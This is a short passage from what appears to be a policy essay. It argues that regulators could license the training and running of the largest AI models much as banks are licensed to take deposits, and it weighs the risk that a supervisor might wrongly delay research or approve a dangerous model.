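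A licence would close this gap if companies needed one to train or run the largest models, as banks need one to take deposits. The supervisor could then attach conditions to internal use and withdraw the licence if the company ignored them. It would also have to decide when a model was too dangerous to run, without an equivalent of the capital ratio used in banking to guide it. A mistake could delay valuable research for months or give government approval to a dangerous model.
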